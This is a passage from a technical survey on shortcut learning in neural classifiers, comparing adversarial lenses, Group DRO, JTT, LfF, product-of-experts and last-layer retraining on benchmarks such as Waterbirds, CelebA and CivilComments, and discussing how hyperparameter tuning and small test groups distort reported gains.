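Random noise can favour the cue because it hides features that cover few pixels more than features that cover many. Suppose the cue is the background of a photograph 224 pixels square, which fills half the image and is brighter or darker than average by 0.02, depending on the class. The signal is a detail of 100 pixels that differs in the same way by 0.05. If the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging the 100 pixels reduces it to 0.05, so the detail alone identifies the class 84% of the time. Averaging the 25,000 background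 pixels reduces it to about 0.003, so the classifier can still identify the class from the background almost perfectly. An ℓ∞ attack has the opposite effect here because it hides faint features. Shifting every pixel by 0.02 erases the difference in the background but leaves more than half of the difference in the detail.

### The adversarial lens

A network can also learn to edit the input to remove the cue. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Minderer, Bachem and colleagues, 2020) calls such a network a lens and uses it in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from labels that a program can generate, such as how far the program has rotated a photograph. This task is meant to make the network recognise objects, but the network can often infer the rotation from the direction of a watermark.

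The lens L turns an image x into an edited image L(x), and the main network F learns to solve the task on the edited images. Training adjusts the lens to minimise

−ℓ(F(L(x)), y) + λ·‖x − L(x)‖²

The first term rewards edits that make the task harder. The second penalises the squared change to the pixels, so a larger λ permits less editing. The method assumes that the features a network learns first are also the easiest for the lens to find and remove.

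Minderer and colleagues tested this by drawing a small arrow on each CIFAR-10 image to show which way was up. They trained a network to predict rotation, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on its representation to recognise the objects. Its accuracy was 17.8% without the lens and 76.8% with it, compared with 81.8% when the images had no arrows. For a second cue, a slight shift between the colour channels, the lens raised accuracy from 19.3% to 73.5%.

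On ImageNet, with no planted cues, the lens improved accuracy by 1.8 to 3.7 points across four self-supervised tasks. One-step adversarial training gained 1.0 to 2.1 points. The lens did not improve SimCLR on ImageNet. SimCLR is a stronger method, and its designers had already chosen blurring and colour changes by hand. However, the lens raised SimCLR's average score on 19 other tasks from 48.8 to 51.5.

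The penalty on pixel changes makes large cues harder for the lens to remove. Changing 400 pixels of a logo by 0.5 adds 100 to the penalty before multiplying by λ, while changing the brightness of a whole 224 by 224 pixel image by 0.1 adds about 500. Minderer and colleagues saw this in practice, finding that the lens could replace random removal of colour but not a step that standardised the colours of whole patches.

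Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, adapted the lens to ordinary classification. One part of their lens produces a mask A, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and another produces a replacement image R. The edited image is

A·R + (1 − A)·x

The lens can edit up to a fraction ρ of the image without penalty. Beyond that, the penalty grows with the average value of the mask. The classifier also trains on unedited copies of the images. Without them, the classifier stopped using the cue once the lens had removed it, the lens then stopped removing it, and the classifier started using it again.

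The table gives accuracy on clean images. The first three rows use CIFAR-10, and the last three use grey photographs of geese and pelicans, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Cue in the training images | Without lens | With lens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| Dot whose colour shows the class | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| Dot whose position shows the class | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| None (geese and pelicans) | 78.9% | 76.1% |
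| Logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Watermark across the picture | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The lens recovered most of the accuracy lost to dots and logos but only about a third of that lost to the watermark, which covered much more of the picture. Müller and colleagues also applied the lens to chest X-rays, where it removed text and markers from the corners. They had no X-rays without these cues to test on, so they relied on maps of the areas that influenced the classifier. These areas shifted towards the lungs, which is encouraging but does not show that diagnoses improved. They left cues such as backgrounds for later work.

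### When the lens deletes the signal

A lens removes whatever features make the task easy, and these may be useful features rather than shortcuts. In Minderer and colleagues' rotation task, a lens with a strict limit on its edits changed dogs' eyes and noses, and one with a looser limit also changed their legs. To avoid losing useful features, they gave the final classifier two representations, one from the edited image and one from the original. This suits a representation meant for many unknown tasks, but not a classifier that must not use a particular cue, because the original image can reintroduce that cue.

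Müller and colleagues instead rely on the cap ρ. For the dots that marked the class by position, the best cap was about 2.5% of the image, roughly the area of the dot. A much larger cap let the lens damage the objects, and accuracy on clean images fell. They found the best value by testing on images without the cue, which a designer who doesn't know the cue does not have.

The cap protects the signal only when the signal is larger than the cue. For the chest X-rays, the cap was 0.25% of the image, or about 125 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. A small nodule could fit in that area, as could a text marker, and if the nodule predicts the diagnosis well, training would push the lens to remove it too.

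Hiding a large cue, such as the background, requires changing much of the image and knowing which parts to keep. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) cuts out the object, generates new surroundings for it, and trains the network to give all versions similar representations. It reports a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds. The method assumes that the object is the signal and the background is the spurious cue.

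Even a perfect edit can leave another cue in place. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) added a watermark to a version of Waterbirds as a second cue. Suppressing the background with edits lowered accuracy on the group tied to the watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and suppressing the watermark lowered accuracy on the group tied to the background from 91.9% to 86.2%. The paper also tested a deliberately bad edit that replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label. A training term that rewards consistent predictions before and after an edit made such mistakes more harmful, because it trains the classifier to ignore the bird.

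## How these regularisers compare with changing the data or the last layer

Most of the methods described so far restrict what a network can learn from its training examples. Some alternatives give more weight to examples that conflict with the shortcut. Another trains the network in the ordinary way and then replaces only its last layer. These alternatives are useful baselines for judging a regulariser because they are simple and often need no more information than tuning the regulariser does.

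### Giving conflicting examples more weight

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds and CelebA, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g)·Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. Each time it processes an example from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by e^(η·loss), rescales the weights to add up to 1, and changes the network in proportion to the group's weight. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.1 and 1.1, then with η = 0.1 the higher-loss group's weight grows from 50% to 88% after 20 updates for each group. The method needs a cue label for every training example.

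Group DRO has little effect if the network can memorise the training set, because the training loss is then almost zero in every group, including the worst. With standard settings, Group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% in CelebA's worst group. A much stronger L2 penalty raised Group DRO's score to 86.7% but lowered ordinary training's to 37.8%. The stronger penalty stops the network from fitting every example, so the objective then determines which examples it gets wrong.

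*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a first network briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network on data that repeats those examples many times. It needs cue labels only in a validation set, to choose settings such as the number of repeats. On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. However, about half of its mistakes were waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training set. Leaving these out lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so JTT apparently helps partly by correcting the imbalance between classes.

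*Learning from Failure* (LfF) trains two networks at the same time. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, give the first network the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is its probability for the right label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient is p^q times that of cross-entropy, so the first network learns most from examples it already finds easy, which tends to strengthen its reliance on the cue. The second network weights each example by

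ℓ₁/(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the two networks' cross-entropy losses on it. Suppose the second network gives the right label a probability of 50%. The example's weight is 0.07 if the first network gives that label 95%, and 0.77 if it gives it 10%. LfF also needs cue labels only for tuning.

A designer who can describe the cue can build a *bias-only model*, which takes as input only the cue or the part of the input that contains it. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) trains the main classifier in an ensemble with such a model, then uses the main classifier alone. One version, a *product of experts*, multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1. On ColorMNIST, colour alone gives odds of 9 to 1 for a label, and the digit alone gives odds of 3 to 1. Colour and digit are independent given the label, so the correct combined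 odds are 27 to 1 when they agree and 3 to 1 for the colour's label when they conflict. If the bias-only model supplies the 9 to 1, the ensemble is most accurate when the main classifier ignores colour and supplies the digit's 3 to 1.

A hypothesis-only adversary penalises the encoder for keeping predictive words that the task also needs, while the ensemble does not. But if the cue always predicts the correct label in training, the bias-only model has almost no loss, and the main classifier gets almost no training signal.

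A small network can replace the bias-only model when nobody can describe the cue. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, weight each training example by 1 − p, where p is the small network's probability for the right label. They added a cue, either a three-pixel line or faint noise, to 30% of the CIFAR-10 images in each class. A logistic regression using only the weights could identify which images contained the cue with about 91% accuracy. When a full-size network produced the weights, accuracy was 70%, no better than assuming that no image contained the cue. A network that is too capable also learns the intended signal, and so gives useful examples low weights. The method needs no cue labels, but no procedure guarantees the right size for the small network.

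### Retraining the last layer

*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) retrains only the last layer and keeps the encoder fixed. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first train a network in the ordinary way. They then replace its last layer with one fitted by logistic regression, with an L1 penalty, on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. They repeat the last-layer fit for ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. DFR needs cue labels for the small set but not for the training set.

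The cue does not predict the label in the balanced set, so using it does little to reduce the new layer's training loss. Balancing also removes the correlation between cue and signal that caused L2 regularisation to put weight on the cue in the earlier two-feature regression.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that DFR worked much better when it retrained the last layer on held-out data than on data the encoder had already seen. The encoder may have memorised the conflicting training examples, so a new last layer could classify them without using the signal. Nguyen (2022) therefore trains the encoder on one part of the training set and the classifier on the other, in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*.

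### Reported scores

The table lists each method's worst-group accuracy and how it uses cue labels. "Balanced subset" means ordinary training after discarding examples until all groups are the same size.

| Method | Cue labels in training set | Cue labels in validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| LfF | None | For tuning | 78.0% | 77.2% |
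| JTT | None | For tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Balanced subset | All examples | For tuning | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | All examples | For tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| DFR | None | For tuning and for training the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |

A balanced subset of Waterbirds has only 224 training images, 56 from each group. Discarding the rest still raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points.

Finding a good subset without cue labels is harder. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five ways of scoring examples and several selection rules on ten datasets. Selecting difficult examples sometimes weakened the correlation between cue and label, but this did not reliably make the classifiers more robust.

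The table combines scores from several papers that tuned their networks differently, so small differences between rows mean little. In the earlier comparison by Puli and colleagues, JTT scored 15 points lower on Waterbirds than it does in the table, and ordinary training scored 26 points higher on CelebA. SITAR's main Waterbirds result cannot be compared with these scores because its training set had no conflicting examples.

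Differences between encoders can also distort comparisons. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, report 91.8% on CelebA for their method, which uses a vision transformer, alongside scores copied from papers that used other encoders. Their baseline without the new components scored 67.4%, about 20 points above the table's score for ordinary training. They also list Group DRO at 86.5% on Waterbirds instead of 91.4%. They classify their method as needing no group labels, but they chose which version to test by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels.

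The CelebA scores also depend on very few photographs. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues point out in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) that the test set has only 180 blond men. If blond men are the worst group, the 0.6-point difference between Group DRO and DFR amounts to about one photograph.

### A signal that the network has learned but underuses

DFR works without changing the encoder, so the representation must already contain enough information to classify most conflicting examples. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird in training. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. It rose to 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds.

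That network had learned to recognise objects on ImageNet before it was trained on Waterbirds, which could explain the result. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder picture, a design they took from Shah and colleagues. When the 0 or 1 always matched the label, the networks relied on it entirely and scored 0% in the worst group. But a logistic regression fitted to their representations on balanced data could predict the class of the harder picture when that picture was another digit or a piece of clothing.

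In these cases the classifier fails mainly because its last layer gives too much weight to the cue and too little to the signal. Tsoy and Konstantinov also traced most of the loss of the signal to the last layer in their localisation experiments. This weakens the case for adversarial discriminators and other methods that alter the encoder, since the encoder may not need correcting.

This explanation fails when the representation lacks the signal. When the digit always matched the label and the lower picture was a car or a truck, logistic regression could not recover the harder class well. It could when the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, so a few conflicting examples can greatly affect what the encoder learns. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard important attributes before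 the last layer. Retraining a classifier on features selected from all layers improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

The last layer also explains only a small part of ImageNet classifiers' preference for texture. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50's last layer on repainted photographs, the share of images with conflicting shape and texture that the network classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Geirhos and colleagues had reached 81% by training the whole network on repainted photographs. Retraining the last layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%.

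*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes that DFR also needs a small dataset in which the cue does not predict the label. A designer cannot build this dataset if the cue always matches the label in the available data.

### Comparisons under the same conditions

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found that much of the apparent progress on unfamiliar data disappeared when they trained and tuned the baseline carefully. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a test suite with nine algorithms and seven image datasets. The algorithms included two adversarial ones, the domain-adversarial network of Ganin and colleagues and a version that conditions on the class. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm in each test and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks.

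"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" concluded that ordinary training performed as well as the state of the art. On PACS, for example, it averaged 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result. Part of that difference may come from the encoder, since the paper used ResNet-50 while most earlier work on PACS used the smaller ResNet-18. The result is evidence against adversarial methods as a general remedy for new image sources. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because ColorMNIST was the only one of the seven datasets built so that the relation between a cue and the label changes from one source to another.

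Delzer and Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested harder conditions, with little data and a very strong cue in both the training and validation sets. It compared Group DRO and DFR with three methods that use explanations of a classifier's decisions. One deletes the cue's direction from the representation, another penalises the classifier's sensitivity to that direction, and the third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), adds altered images to the training set. The explanation-based methods generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and CFKD was the most consistent.

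Two features of the study favour that result. Bender also led the development of CFKD, and the study applied Group DRO to an already biased network instead of using it from the start of training. However, DFR does work poorly when data is scarce, because it can use only as many examples from each group as the smallest group contains. Every method except CFKD also needed group labels. When Delzer and Bender obtained these automatically by clustering maps of the pixels behind each decision, the approach worked poorly for complex features and very small groups.

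The best method also depends on the task. *UNMASK* used the surface patterns it discovered to define groups, then compared several methods on BERT. The table gives accuracy on HANS and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. "Group-weighted" means the ensemble also weights examples to balance the groups.

| Method | HANS | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 66.0% |
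| Product of experts, group-weighted | 65.0% | 64.7% |
| DFR | No improvement | 71.8% |

DFR was the best method on CivilComments but did not help on HANS, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs by 3.4 points. According to *UNMASK*, DFR failed on HANS because a new last layer cannot correct for grammatical patterns spread across three classes. BERT may also never have learned the sentence structure that HANS requires, in which case no last layer could recover it. On CivilComments, the representation probably separates comments that attack a group from those that only mention it, clearly enough for a new last layer to use the difference.

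LEACE, the linear erasure method, similarly raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to 65.4% but lowered it by about 15 points on MultiNLI. Word overlap is closely tied to the relation between two sentences, so erasing its direction probably also removes some of the information the classifier needs.

A method can also do worse than no correction when there are two cues. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that alter the representation from a frozen CLIP model. Three of these methods use a language model to name likely cues and then suppress the corresponding directions. They were tested on UrbanCars, a set of vehicle images in which both the background and a second object predict the class in training. A linear classifier on the unaltered representation scored 38.7% in the worst group. The same kind of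 classifier scored 3.2% after PRISM, 8.1% after RoboShot and 11.3% after a simpler version of PRISM.

Giving the two versions of PRISM the correct names of both cues raised their scores only to 17.7% and 21.0%. Mertia and colleagues suggest that the directions for the two cues overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. Suppressing several directions can also remove information about the class. All these scores are multiples of 1/62, so the worst group probably has only 62 test images, but chance does not easily explain differences this large.

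### Why tuning needs conflicting examples

Average validation accuracy tends to favour settings that preserve the shortcut. Suppose one classifier is right on 99% of the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 60% of those where it conflicts, while another is right on 95% and 90%. If 5% of the validation examples conflict, the first averages 97.1% and the second 94.8%, so a designer who looks only at the average will choose the first. If none conflict, the validation set contains no evidence for choosing the second.

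When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. The same change lowered LfF's from 78.0% to 44.1%, and on CelebA both methods lost at least 40 points. Both methods train without cue labels, but most of their reported benefit depends on having those labels for tuning.

The validation set can be fairly small. JTT scored 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the usual validation set, or 119 images, but 76.0% with a twentieth. With very few conflicting examples, the choice of settings becomes almost random. Suppose a designer uses ten conflicting examples to compare 20 settings, each of which gives 80% accuracy on such examples in general. If the settings make independent errors, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will get all ten right. Delzer and Bender found that having too few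 minority examples made tuning unreliable in practice.

Researchers who choose settings on the test set report this luck as a gain. On a group of 180 test images, a classifier that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 3 points. The highest-scoring of 20 equally good settings would score almost 6 points too high on average if their errors were independent. In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because different settings tend to fail on the same images. Test data can also reveal the direction of the shift, as when researchers tuned adversaries on VQA-CP's reversed answers.

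Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and they tested three such rules. The first uses held-out data from the training sources, which assumes that the test source is similar to them. The second trains on all but one of the training sources and validates on the one left out, which assumes that the test source differs from the training sources as they differ from one another. The third validates on the test source itself. To limit the advantage this gives, they allowed only 20 checks for each algorithm and no early stopping, and they did not consider this rule's results a valid benchmark.

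Kirichenko and colleagues argue that a designer with cue-labelled data should use it for training as well as tuning. A fair test of a regulariser tuned on such data would therefore compare it with DFR, using the same encoder and labelled examples. Puli and colleagues tuned spectral decoupling with cue labels, and it still scored lower on Waterbirds and CelebA than DFR did in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments. This comparison is only rough because the training differed.

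### Checks for a claim of success

Higher worst-group accuracy on one benchmark can come from better tuning, a stronger encoder or a correction for class imbalance. Five checks help to separate these explanations from a real reduction in shortcut learning:

- *A fresh attacker.* Researchers who claim to have removed the cue from a representation should measure leakage with nonlinear attackers as well as linear ones. This check is unnecessary for methods that claim only to stop the final classifier from using the cue. DFR leaves the whole representation in place and can still work.
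- *Intervention on the cue.* Changing the cue while keeping the right answer should have less effect on the prediction than it did before. Researchers should also change any other known cues, since suppressing one can increase reliance on another.
- *In-distribution cost.* As Teney and colleagues recommended for VQA-CP, the same trained model should supply both the in-distribution and the out-of-distribution score. DFR lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments. Scores for each group can reveal further costs. With a product of experts on CivilComments, the groups from *UNMASK* gave higher accuracy on harmless comments that mentioned an identity than groups based on single words did, but lower accuracy on toxic ones.
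- *Several seeds.* Researchers should repeat training with different random starting points and, ideally, repeat the search for settings too, as DomainBed did. Repeated training does not remove the uncertainty from a small test group. Ten runs on CelebA still use the same 180 blond men.
- *A case with no cue.* The method should do little harm when there is no shortcut to suppress. SITAR lost almost six points in such a test. On film reviews, where *UNMASK* found no shortcut, ordinary training scored 92.1%, DFR 91.9% and a product of experts 92.0%. Methods that search for unknown cues need this check as well. Vitry and colleagues treat a feature as a likely cue if its score exceeds 0.55, but report only that no feature scored above 0.7 in networks trained on unbiased digits, which leaves room for false alarms.
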